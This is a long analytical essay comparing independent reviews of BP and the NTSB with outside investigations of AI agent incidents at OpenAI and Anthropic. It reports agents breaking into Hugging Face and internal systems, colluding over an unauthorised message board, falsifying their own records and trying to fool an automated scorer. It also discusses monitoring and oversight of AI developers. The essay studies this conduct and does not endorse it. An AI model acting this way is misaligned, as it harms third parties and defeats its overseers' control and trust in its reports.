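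The members had little future work to lose (a low V in the earlier condition for when a reviewer gains by shading a report), since this was a single assignment and most of them had established careers elsewhere or had retired. The chance of exposure (q) was unusually high, because the Chemical Safety Board was investigating the same company and injured workers and bereaved families were suing it. A lenient report could have been contradicted within months. The outside engineers had more reason to avoid offending BP, since one of the two firms had been selling safety services to refineries for over 25 years.

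The panel's independence had limits. It said it had too little information to conclude whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety to cut costs, which may be the question the public most wanted answered. It also said it had seen nothing to suggest anyone at BP had acted in bad faith. Both statements may well be fair, but the panel was in a weak position to make the second because it could not demand documents.

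In *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt, Chairman and CEO, U.S. Chemical Safety Board*, Merritt called the panel's work thorough, independent and credible. Her agency had an interest in the panel's success because it had asked for the panel, but it also knew the case well enough to notice a whitewash.

#### What the federal investigation added

The Chemical Safety Board explained the explosion itself. Its early findings, which the panel's report summarises, were that staff had started up a tower despite a faulty level indicator and alarm. Flammable material then escaped through a drum that vented straight into the air instead of to a flare, which would have burned it off safely. Everyone who died was in or near temporary trailers, some of which were only 121 feet from the release.

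The federal investigators also looked beyond BP. OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, had cited a similar drum at the refinery as unsafe in 1992, then dropped the citation. A panel instructed to study BP's management had little reason to pursue the dropped citation. The investigators also asked the oil industry's trade association to write new guidance on where to put trailers, so that other companies would move theirs.

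In its final report, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that failings at all levels of BP had caused the disaster, and told the company to appoint a director with expertise in process safety. The two inquiries supported each other, because the panel found that the problems extended to refineries that had not exploded, and the board showed how such problems could kill people.

### Safety at BP afterwards

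BP announced on the day of publication that it would carry out the recommendations, as Reliable Plant reported. One was that BP's board hire an independent monitor for at least five years and publish the monitor's annual reports. In May 2007 BP chose L. Duane Wilson, a member of the panel, according to PI Process Instrumentation's *BP Names Ind. Expert to Review Safety Systems* (2007). Wilson already understood the recommendations and did not need months to learn about the refineries. But someone who helped write the recommendations may be too ready to believe that they are working, and Wilson reported to the board of the company he was checking.

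The panel also wanted BP to measure its progress, and suggested an index:

process incident index = incident count × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

The count includes fires, explosions, hazardous releases and serious injuries, and a death counts as ten. A plant with a count of 32 over 800,000 working hours would score 8, the count per 100 full-time workers per year. The index gives managers something to track between disasters, but it depends on people reporting incidents, and the panel thought BP's refineries were probably underreporting them.

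The U.S. Chemical Safety Board followed up on its recommendation about safety measurements. BP replied that it was tracking fires, leaks, overdue inspections and other indicators, and the Board judged that senior executives were getting the information. The Board relied on what BP had told it, so its judgment was good evidence that BP had a reporting system but weaker evidence that the refineries were safer.

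Other evidence was less encouraging. In 2009 OSHA proposed $87 million in fines at Texas City, mostly for hazards that it said BP had agreed to fix after the explosion but had not fixed. In April 2010 an explosion at a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and caused an enormous oil spill. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling put the economic losses in the tens of billions of dollars.

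The panel had reviewed refineries, not drilling, so it can't be faulted for missing a problem on a rig. But it mainly criticized BP's senior management, which was responsible for both. It had also warned that BP had failed to apply the lessons of the 2000 accidents at its Grangemouth plant in Scotland to its American refineries. The panel may still have had an effect, since nobody knows how many refinery accidents would have happened without it. The case is much stronger evidence that a company-funded review can be credible than that it can be effective.

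### Finding causes without assigning blame

The NTSB does not assign fault, and BP's panel was told not to. One reason is that blame can end an inquiry too soon. At Texas City, an investigator looking for a culprit could have stopped at whoever started up the tower, without asking why managers had signed a work order that put off repairing the level instrument until after the start-up, or why trailers were nearby.

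Another reason is that people who expect punishment tend to keep quiet. Workers at BP's refineries spoke to the panel's staff without a company lawyer or union official in the room. There was no transcript, and the staff promised not to tell BP what the workers had said. But company lawyers attended the interviews with senior managers, who may have been more guarded as a result. The panel later urged BP to let workers report unsafe acts without fear of punishment, unless the acts were reckless.

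The law supports this separation in aviation by keeping the NTSB's final report out of court, as slides published by the National Academies note. If juries could read its conclusions, the parties would have even more reason to fight over the wording. But lawyers can still obtain the factual material. Pilots' unions have opposed video cameras in cockpits partly because they fear the recordings could be misused despite the legal safeguards.

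Keeping investigations independent puts crash victims' families at some disadvantage. Daily Journal's *The Role of the NTSB in Aircraft Accident Litigation* explains that their lawyers cannot join the investigation, even though taking an engine apart may spoil evidence they need. Mistakes are also difficult to challenge. In a case described in Kreindler's *DC Circuit Court Rules NTSB Crash Investigation Findings Not Subject to Judicial*, a man named Joshi gave the NTSB an engineering firm's analysis that disputed its findings, and the agency declined to change them. The federal appeals court in Washington held that it could not review the decision, because a finding of probable cause has no legal consequences.

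A review that avoids blame is easiest to defend when somebody else can hold the company to account. BP paid OSHA a $21 million fine over Texas City and faced lawsuits from victims while the panel was still working. If an AI company's only outside review assigns no blame, the company gets a gentle inquiry without also facing one that could hold it to account.

### What aviation investigators have that AI investigators lack

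Some people have called for NTSB-style access after AI incidents, but aviation has advantages that access alone would not provide. Investigators usually have wreckage to examine and flight recorders built to survive the crash. The NTSB processed 529 recording devices in the 2025 financial year, according to Aero Corner's *What Is the NTSB?*. Many kinds of accident recur, so investigators can compare a new crash with old ones. They have also had nearly 60 years to improve their methods.

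An AI company's logs can be more detailed than a flight recorder's data, since they may include every command an agent gave. But the company usually decides what to log and how long to keep it, and a full record of a model's actions may not show why it took them. Investigators also have few earlier incidents to compare with a new one, and models change so quickly that a lesson about one may not apply to its successor.

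The party system would be hard to copy too. After a plane crash, the airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union all understand the aircraft and have different interests. One AI company may have built the model, run it and kept the logs, so there would be no expert with different interests to notice missing evidence. An organisation that an AI agent broke into could sometimes fill that role, because it has its own records of the attack. But when a failure stays inside the company, investigators would need the power to secure the logs themselves before anyone could delete them.

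## Outside investigations of AI agent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

Unlike aviation investigators, who can secure evidence without a company's permission, outsiders who investigate AI companies have had to rely on what the company agrees to show them. An early example began in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. He was back within days, and a new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the events. The firm held dozens of interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents, but OpenAI published only a summary, in March 2024. According to the summary, trust had broken down, the old board had acted within its discretion, and Altman's conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI announced the same day that he would rejoin the board. WilmerHale may have been thorough and fair, but the public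 could not compare the summary with the firm's full findings.

METR and Redwood Research gave the public far more information in August 2026, when they published their investigation of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. But OpenAI's terms prevented them from investigating most questions about the company itself.

### The investigators and their seven questions

OpenAI chose the investigators. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood worked under contract to METR. They took no fee, though OpenAI paid for the computing. The original plan was for two days on site. After the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back for two more two-day visits. OpenAI could have ended their access by not inviting them back, so it never needed a right to dismiss them.

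METR had already set out publicly what such an investigation should cover. As The Decoder reported, it wanted investigators to ask what "motives" drove an agent's misbehaviour and how those motives arose from training and deployment. METR published these proposals on 28 July and reached its agreement with OpenAI the next day. The agreement listed seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI intend them for release?
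2. What instructions had the agents received?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the test they were taking contribute to their behaviour?

The first six resemble questions that METR had proposed, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. Three of METR's other topics are missing: whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training produced the behaviour. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies.

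The seventh question was reasonable. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software, and its designers estimate that the permitted method cannot work on 30 to 40% of the target programs. Wijk and colleagues concluded that impossible tasks pushed agents to look for ways to cheat. But while the investigators could examine this explanation, which attributes the behavior to a test that other people had designed, they could not examine whether OpenAI's training was a cause.

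OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), describes a training run that contributed to the main model. During that run, agents increasingly communicated without permission and probed systems they were not supposed to touch, and training then reinforced some of the probing. This is a damaging admission, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing it, but no outsider had the job of checking whether it was complete.

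OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. It said that a model gained administrator access to an internal software service on the first date and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on the second. Hugging Face's records support the end date, but the investigators had no mandate to confirm the start date. The period is sensible for a study of what the agents did to Hugging Face, but too narrow for a study of how OpenAI lost control of its agents, which had been leaving each other messages since May and continued to break into OpenAI's own systems until 19 July.

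### When the full data arrived

The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems, so they had to ask for data and then work out what was missing. On their first visit, from the evening of 29 July to 31 July, they began with about 80 transcripts selected by OpenAI, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI added about 200 more during the visit, and late on the last day it supplied all 1.2 million entries from the message board the agents had used. The first draft warned that the investigators could not draw confident conclusions.

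On 3 August they sent OpenAI a list of the broader data they would need. They also offered to continue with the data they already had, provided they could describe its limits. OpenAI chose to have them continue because collecting everything would take much longer.

During their second visit, the investigators estimated how much of the agents' activity was missing from their transcripts. They took 100 messages from the board at random, found that 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and could trace only three of the 15 to an agent in the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and traced roughly a quarter. So when the investigators submitted their second draft on 7 August, the transcripts they had read did not include most of the agents' activity in the attack.

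OpenAI could have let the investigators publish then, with a warning about the gap, but instead it produced 1,196 transcripts for their third visit, on 15 and 16 August. It selected these with a simple search for any agent that had used the board, which left less room for choosing convenient examples. When the investigators traced another 100 random messages, they found the exact action behind 93 and the likely agent behind six more. They estimate that their transcripts cover well over 95% of the agents' activity on the board by author, though some transcripts have gaps. A sample of 100 is a little small for that claim, since the true figure could be slightly below 95%, but the result is far better than the first sample's.

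This check is one of the best features of the investigation. The regulators in the Independent Foreclosure Review never required anything similar, so they could not tell how many errors their consultants had missed. The check's one weakness is that the messages came from a copy of the board that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI made the copy on 20 July, after agents had gained control of the system that stored the board. The investigators think it unlikely that agents had altered the messages, but they could not rule it out.

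The late data also changed the findings. The investigators did not discover until their third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own records. They also learned that a word they had taken for a stage of the agents' project was the name of a leading agent. If OpenAI had not invited them back in mid-August, their report would have omitted one of its most alarming findings, and readers could not have known it was missing.

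#### The missing model

An internal research model ran about 95% of the agents in the attack, and the investigators could not use it. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers had no access either. Locking up a model that had just attacked another company was a sensible precaution, but the investigators could then study only what the agents had done. With access, they could have changed one condition at a time, such as whether a task was possible, and seen whether the model still misbehaved. Supervised tests on an isolated computer might have allowed this while keeping the model contained, though they would have taken time and carried some security risk.

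### Using one of the models involved to read the evidence

Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which a person reading 250 words a minute would finish in about 50 hours. Reading 1,300 transcripts of a million tokens each would take more than 30 working years. The investigators had six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack.

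Wijk and colleagues report that one of these analysis agents overlooked a large amount of data and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an attacking agent's deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. When the investigators had another agent review that case, it suggested the first description might have been too harsh. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, far more than three people could check. The investigators did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed.

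These weaknesses mostly affect the reassuring findings. The investigators found few signs that agents were trying to deceive people, as opposed to the automated scorer, and no case in which an agent successfully changed earlier entries in its transcript. Both findings depend on a fallible and possibly sympathetic AI reader having missed nothing important. The findings that hundreds of agents joined the attack and that some falsified records are fairly secure, because an AI reader that makes excuses for other agents is unlikely to invent misconduct, and the investigators inspected the most important examples themselves.

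A model from another developer could have reread a sample of the transcripts to check the first reading. OpenAI might have refused to send its transcripts to a competitor, but it could have run one of the many capable models with freely downloadable weights on its own computers.

### What OpenAI could remove or change

OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. The investigators tried to agree with OpenAI on wording to mark each cut. If they could not agree, the report would open with a statement that something important was missing. The published statement says that, apart from the cuts marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing "important to our conclusions".

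METR opened its November assessment of Anthropic by saying that the company had cut most of the best evidence. METR's willingness to publish this makes it more believable when it gives another company a clean statement.

The statement covers only the investigators' conclusions, and OpenAI had decided what many of those could be about. One of the marked cuts removed details of how OpenAI had trained and used the main model. Those details had little bearing on the sequence of the attack but would be very important for understanding why the model behaved as it did. OpenAI also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, citing intellectual property. The investigators' private version had more than 100, and they paraphrased some of the quotations they could not include.

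The statement does not cover edits that the investigators made themselves after hearing from OpenAI. The company sent comments or cuts on 2, 12, 20 and 24 August, and the investigators corrected errors and changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone. This may have made the report more accurate, since OpenAI's staff understood the systems better than the investigators did. But Deloitte's watered-down report for Standard Chartered also went through an exchange of drafts that readers could not see. The investigators admit that concern about discouraging future invitations influenced their judgment calls, which gives readers more reason than usual to want to see the drafts. They could have reduced doubt about the edits by listing the substantive changes they made at OpenAI's request, or by giving a third party a copy of each draft when they sent it to the company.

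### What the two reports found

Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep separate, communicated through the unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. About 7% of the transcripts contained records that agents had falsified, apparently all in small and fairly obvious experiments. The investigators found between three and six agents that had thought of alerting a human, but none did.

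The investigators also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool an automated scorer, rather than to steal the answers to their test, which was the usual explanation. The agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of finding each other, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. OpenAI's own post still calls looking up solutions online a primary driver, though it adds that many agents kept going because of what they believed about the scorer. The motive matters because a model that tries to mislead whoever checks its work is a more serious safety problem than one that copies an answer.

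OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, compared OpenAI's 37-page report with the investigators' 91-page one. OpenAI's report is almost entirely prose and omits the exact instructions its researchers gave the agents. The investigators do not reproduce the instructions either, but they report that the instructions clearly told agents to use only the permitted method, which rules out the simplest excuse, that nobody had told the agents what was off limits.

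The shorter report reveals more about OpenAI's own conduct because it covers the whole period from May to July. In late May, according to OpenAI, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to the ExploitGym test but advised that nobody needed to stop it. On 5 July they found that agents had taken over an internal service. OpenAI repaired the service and restarted the tests two days later, while the leaders handling the incident still did not understand that agents had been working together. The next breakout began on 8 July, and OpenAI did not detect it until 19 July.

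The most embarrassing facts about OpenAI's management come from OpenAI's own report. A company interested only in its reputation would probably have left some of them out. But OpenAI also decided how to describe them, and the report gives no names and little explanation of who knew what. The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but as an adviser to OpenAI. METR and Redwood did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking it was outside their remit. Their independent report does not confirm OpenAI's account of most of these events, though someone reading the two together could easily assume it does.

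### Whether the investigation was independent

Some online commenters argued that an investigation is not independent, however good the work, if the company chooses the dates, approves the questions, cuts the text and controls future invitations. Several praised the investigators and blamed OpenAI. One compared the investigation to WilmerHale's review, and another said that no other industry would call it independent.

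PwC was nominally an independent assessor of Facebook, but it relied on Facebook's own list of controls. Some companies have accepted stricter terms. BP chose and paid for the panel that reviewed its refineries, yet it could not change the panel's text or remove a member without the panel's consent. METR and Redwood were financially more independent than BP's panel but had less control over what they published. The comparison suggests that control of the text can matter more than who pays for the review.

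Another critic argued that the investigators should have withdrawn publicly once they learned that the agents had begun coordinating before the period covered by nearly all of their data. A reply in the same discussion noted that the report openly says root causes were outside the agreed scope. This answers the charge of concealment, but the terms themselves are still open to criticism. Withdrawing would have greatly harmed the public by leaving it with only OpenAI's account. Threatening to withdraw could still have been useful, because OpenAI had something to lose if the investigators it chose walked out. Evaluators would be in a stronger position if they published minimum terms in advance and refused work that fell short of them. METR came close to publishing such terms in its proposals of 28 July, but the next day it accepted an agreement that left out three of the topics it had proposed.

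The investigators' main defence is that OpenAI brought them in early, answered their questions and gave them more data when they asked. I think they are right about the data but too generous in calling the exercise an excellent precedent. Their account of what the agents did is credible because they checked whether their evidence was complete and reached conclusions that were unwelcome to OpenAI. Hugging Face, which had published its own account in July, could also have contradicted them if they had got the attack wrong. But OpenAI had already admitted the attack, so it risked less from this investigation than it would have from one into why its staff had not stopped the tests in June. If other companies follow this precedent, the public will learn a lot about misbehaving agents but much less about the people who were supposed to control them.

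### METR's investigation of four incidents at Anthropic

Anthropic agreed to broader terms in September 2026, and preparations for METR's review uncovered a fourth incident before METR had published anything. Anthropic had found the first three, described in its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), by searching 141,006 test runs. It said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it planned an independent review with METR. While gathering transcripts for METR, staff found some that the first search had missed, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Missed Fourth Claude Network Breakout*. Those transcripts led to the discovery of the fourth incident, which Anthropic disclosed on 9 September.

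Anthropic relied on AI agents to search the transcripts, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI. The first search missed one of the four incidents now known. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no more cases, Infosecurity Magazine reports. That result is reassuring only if the wider search was better at spotting incidents than the first. METR could test this by planting invented break-ins among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds. If the search found only 15 out of 20, for example, Anthropic could not safely conclude that there were only four incidents.

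Other organisations also hold some records. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. The public did not depend on Anthropic to discover this problem.

According to the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd, METR's agreement runs for an initial eight weeks and can be extended by mutual consent. It also allows METR to see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to speak to employees, who are free to share confidential information with METR. By comparison, the investigators at OpenAI had six days and hardly any data from outside the main week, and they spoke with nine researchers.

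The wider range of transcripts matters most because it lets METR examine whether the incidents belong to a pattern. SecurityWeek reports that in one incident the model disregarded the possibility that it was harming real systems. Anthropic says this kind of behaviour has shifted considerably in later generations, a claim that is convenient for the company and that METR could also test with the transcripts. Only someone with access to the later models' records can check it.

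Requiring mutual consent to extend the agreement is a weakness. If METR found something serious in the seventh week, Anthropic could let the agreement lapse without having to accuse METR of anything. It would be safer to extend the agreement automatically, up to some limit, whenever METR said its work was unfinished.

In the table below, a term counts as genuine if it makes an unwelcome finding easier to reach or harder to hide, and as reputational if it leaves the company to decide whether such findings are reached or disclosed.

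| Term | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Reputational: OpenAI chose them | Reputational: Anthropic chose METR |
| Pay | Genuine: no fee, but free computing | Probably genuine: METR's policy is to take no fee |
| Removal | Reputational: OpenAI granted access one visit at a time | Mixed: eight weeks, but Anthropic can refuse an extension |
| Scope | Reputational: narrow dates, nothing on training or remedies | More genuine: other periods are open to METR |
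| Access | Genuine by the third visit, except for the main model | Genuine on paper: transcripts and staff |
| Reporting line | Reputational: drafts went to OpenAI | Unclear |
| Publication | Mixed: OpenAI could cut, but the investigators could tell readers | Unclear |
| Follow-up | Reputational: nobody outside had to check the remedies | Unclear |

METR does not appear to have published its findings on the four incidents by early December. Eight weeks from the announcement was 4 November. The two sides may have extended the work, and after its last visit to OpenAI, METR took ten days and two more rounds of comments to publish, so the delay is not evidence of a problem. METR's assessment of 5 November is about the pace of Anthropic's research and is separate from the incident report.

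That assessment still gives reason to worry about how much Anthropic might cut. The company said its redactions were meant to withhold information that could help other AI developers move faster. That should justify far fewer cuts in a report on break-ins, because describing what a model did to somebody else's computers and how staff responded would rarely help a competitor train a better model. Anthropic could reasonably ask METR to leave out details that would help an attacker, but it would need a different reason to remove most of the evidence again.

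## Evaluators with continuing access inside Anthropic and OpenAI

METR's investigators arrived at OpenAI after the company's agents had attacked Hugging Face. An evaluator already working there might have noticed the trouble earlier. Until recently, outsiders often tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the danger also comes from a company's procedures, such as monitoring that misses some of the places where a model runs. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in this argument. But the argument is sound, because an internal research model ran most of the agents in the attack,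 and a test of a finished public model would not have covered that internal model.

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to embed evaluators. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that both companies sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they were concerned about trade secrets. Anthropic announced its terms two days after that report, and OpenAI announced its own a month later.

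### The two sets of terms

Anthropic gave six METR staff company computers and a place to work. They can use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessment team can, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions.

Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. They include SecureBio, which works on biological threats, and Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture fits this description less well than METR, because Anthropic pays Accenture. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it benefits when customers believe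 AI is safe. Anthropic may be right to give METR the widest rights, but the public will find it harder to check Accenture's work, and Accenture has more commercial reason to judge Anthropic leniently.

Anthropic is also in early discussions with Hugging Face. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Outsiders can rerun a test on a public model, but embedded work is hard to repeat because they cannot go back through a company's private records.

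OpenAI gave each of its four assessors a separate subject. Mowshowitz quotes the main terms.

- Apollo will send six people for four months to examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' controls, that demanding tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests missed. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.) OpenAI has also agreed in principle to a second METR assessment, of its monitoring.
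- Transluce will spend six weeks judging how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating.
- Goodfire will help to monitor and debug training runs.

METR's subject is the most interesting of these because the Hugging Face investigators were not allowed to ask how training had produced the agents' behaviour. METR can now sample versions of a model from different stages of a training run and set its own priorities within that run. But OpenAI chose the run, and it may not be the one that produced the agents in the attack.

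The table compares METR's position at Anthropic with the terms at OpenAI.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose all four organisations and must approve each Transluce team member |
| Pay | No fee, but free use of models | METR and Transluce take no fee; OpenAI covers Transluce's computing |
| Removal | Anthropic could withdraw access | Apollo has four months and Transluce six weeks; renewal needs OpenAI's agreement |
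| Scope | Risk assessments, including the pace of research | One main subject for each assessor |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models, records and staff; OpenAI rules on Transluce's further requests |
| Reporting line | METR publishes its own assessments | A board committee gets Transluce's full findings; Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| Publication | No veto, and METR can disclose redactions | Redactions and requested delays; Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
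| Follow-up | METR stays, but cannot make Anthropic act | Second Transluce assessment intended for early 2027; assessors cannot make OpenAI act |

Anthropic's terms are better on access and duration. Duration matters because the benefits of corporate monitors seem to have faded after the monitors left. OpenAI's terms are better on the reporting line, at least for Transluce. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI over access or redactions, it can appeal to executives and then to a board committee, or go directly to the committee. The committee is above OpenAI's managers and will receive the unredacted report, so it can see exactly what they removed.

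Under OpenAI's most unusual rule, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the company skipped a safety test, and no record confirms it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can tell readers that it declined and how this limits the conclusions, but not what the engineer said. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes. Attesting also puts the company on record, and an attestation that later proved false would be very damaging. But the rule gives managers control over the kind of evidence that was most useful at BP's refineries, where workers spoke in confidence and the panel did not need BP's permission to use what they said.

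OpenAI has promised not to remove a finding from Apollo's reports simply because it is unfavourable. The promise is valuable but would be hard to enforce, because an unfavourable finding about an unreleased model will nearly always also contain confidential information.

### How far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research

METR's 5 November 2026 assessment is the best evidence so far of what continuing access can achieve. METR asked how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. The answer matters to people outside the company because AI that helps build its own successors could become dangerous faster than anyone can prepare safeguards.

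Anthropic had already given the public an answer in its August Risk Report, which described a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". At a factor of 2, researchers would finish in six months what would otherwise take a year.

METR could compare that statement with a private version of the same report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version gave Anthropic's central estimate as just below 2, and that the company thought this figure was more likely too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used one of the company's leading indicators from the private version to calculate a factor of 1.97. METR thought the public would have learned more from "roughly two" than from "less than two".

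METR was right about this. At a factor of 1.97, a year's research takes about 185 days, and at a factor of 2 it takes about 182. No company can measure its own productivity precisely enough to tell these apart. Anthropic's public statement accurately described its best guess but left out the company's own doubts, which would have changed how a careful reader understood the statement.

METR's own estimate was close to the private figure. Most of the staff who worked on the assessment judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast. This differs a little from the speed of research as a whole, because models could improve quickly at tasks with a clear measure of success but more slowly at vaguer ones, such as deciding which experiment is worth running. The estimate is also a judgement rather than a measurement, and apparently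 not everyone on the team shared it.

On the same day, METR published a second document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on what the finding meant for Anthropic's safety rules. METR agreed with the company that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

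The public learned this 113 days after the date in question. If research was moving at double speed, Anthropic had by then made more than seven months of progress at the old rate. An evaluator with continuing access should be able to notice a crossed threshold much sooner, but the public benefits only if the evaluator can also report it quickly.

Nobody had to work inside Anthropic to expose the most embarrassing finding, the difference between the public and private statements. METR needed the private document and permission to discuss it, and Jurkovic and colleagues had also read an internal version of the August report without employee-like access. Such access matters more for METR's own estimate of the acceleration, which rested on a much wider range of evidence. Unfortunately, the public cannot see most of that evidence.

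### Reading a report without its evidence

METR states at the top of the assessment that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. An embedded evaluator is there to see non-public information, so this right covered nearly everything that made the assessment worth doing. Anthropic cut most of METR's best evidence on the grounds that the details could help competitors, but it left in the highest-level conclusions about risk.

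METR could disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended on the removed material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing from the published argument, and roughly where most of the gaps are, so they will not assume that the missing evidence never existed. They also know that the evaluators had more support for their conclusions than the published text contains.

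But readers cannot tell from a disclosed redaction whether the evaluators interpreted the hidden evidence correctly. This limitation is serious here because METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty, and they cannot test that judgement.

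Redaction can raise the error rate of published judgements even when the evaluator is honest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evaluator makes 100 difficult judgements and gets 20 of them wrong. If outside scientists can read all the evidence and catch half of the errors, 90 judgements remain, of which 10, or 11%, are wrong. If redaction keeps the scientists from seeing the evidence, all 100 remain and 20% are wrong, which is nearly double the rate.

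The cuts may also bias the remaining evidence. Competitors would most like to know which uses of AI speed up research the most, so a company that redacts for commercial reasons will tend to remove the strongest evidence of acceleration. Readers who judged only by the published evidence might then underestimate how fast Anthropic is moving. METR's conclusions, which Anthropic did not cut, partly protect against this. Some redactions were also hard to describe without revealing the redacted information, so the account of what is missing may be vaguer in places than METR would have liked.

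Under its older terms with METR, Anthropic had more power but did not use it. It cut nothing from the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, who made only minor changes after hearing its comments. The difference between that review and the assessment of 5 November, two weeks later, is probably that Jurkovic and colleagues worked from a single report and knew few secrets. Anthropic had not become more secretive in between. An evaluator with deeper access learns more that a company would want to hide, so deeper access does not automatically give the public better evidence.

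The November assessment fell well short of a standard that Cotra (2026), a METR staff member writing in a personal capacity, had proposed six weeks earlier. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* argues that evaluators should publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as they can. Outsiders would still have to trust an evaluator not to lie, but they could form their own view on the hard scientific questions, and rival companies could copy safety methods that worked. Cotra thought the Hugging Face report came fairly close to this standard, although it left out the investigators' code and their instructions to their AI tools.

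Cotra accepts that some redaction for intellectual property is unavoidable. The case for it is stronger in a report on the pace of research than in most safety reports, because describing the methods that speed up one company would help its competitors speed up too. Publishing them could worsen the race that worries METR. But the same argument could justify removing almost any detail of how a leading company works, since it might help a rival. Readers cannot tell whether Anthropic removed only what it had to, even though METR is allowed to disclose the cuts.

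### Who supports METR

METR's influence depends on whether people trust its judgement, so its ties to AI companies matter more when people cannot see its evidence. It takes no money from those companies and is funded mainly by donations. The supporters it names include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at the conference organisation TED), several large foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the AI Security Institute. It also earns a little from advising the European AI Office. METR's *Updates* record that it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it does not need fees from Anthropic to survive.

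METR refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Its conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where possible and disclosing the rest in its reports. These rules are good but cover some ties better than others.

Free access to models is the clearest exception. AI companies charge for the use of their models by the token, but they give METR large numbers of tokens for free. METR uses them for its general research and engineering as well as for evaluations. It cannot pay salaries with tokens, and testing a model requires running it, so free use for an evaluation is closer to letting an auditor into the building than to paying a fee. Free use for other research is more like a gift. In either case, METR would lose something valuable if a company became angry and stopped providing free tokens.

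Staff who move between evaluators and companies also tie the two together. An evaluator who hopes to work at Anthropic next year has a reason to be agreeable now. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, and how much good those periods do will depend on their length. A company under a US corporate monitorship must promise not to employ its monitor for at least two years. A similar gap would be harder on AI evaluators, who are often young and have few other potential employers, and some able people might refuse the work. The restriction is probably still justified for the few who lead an assessment, but perhaps not for everyone who helps with one.

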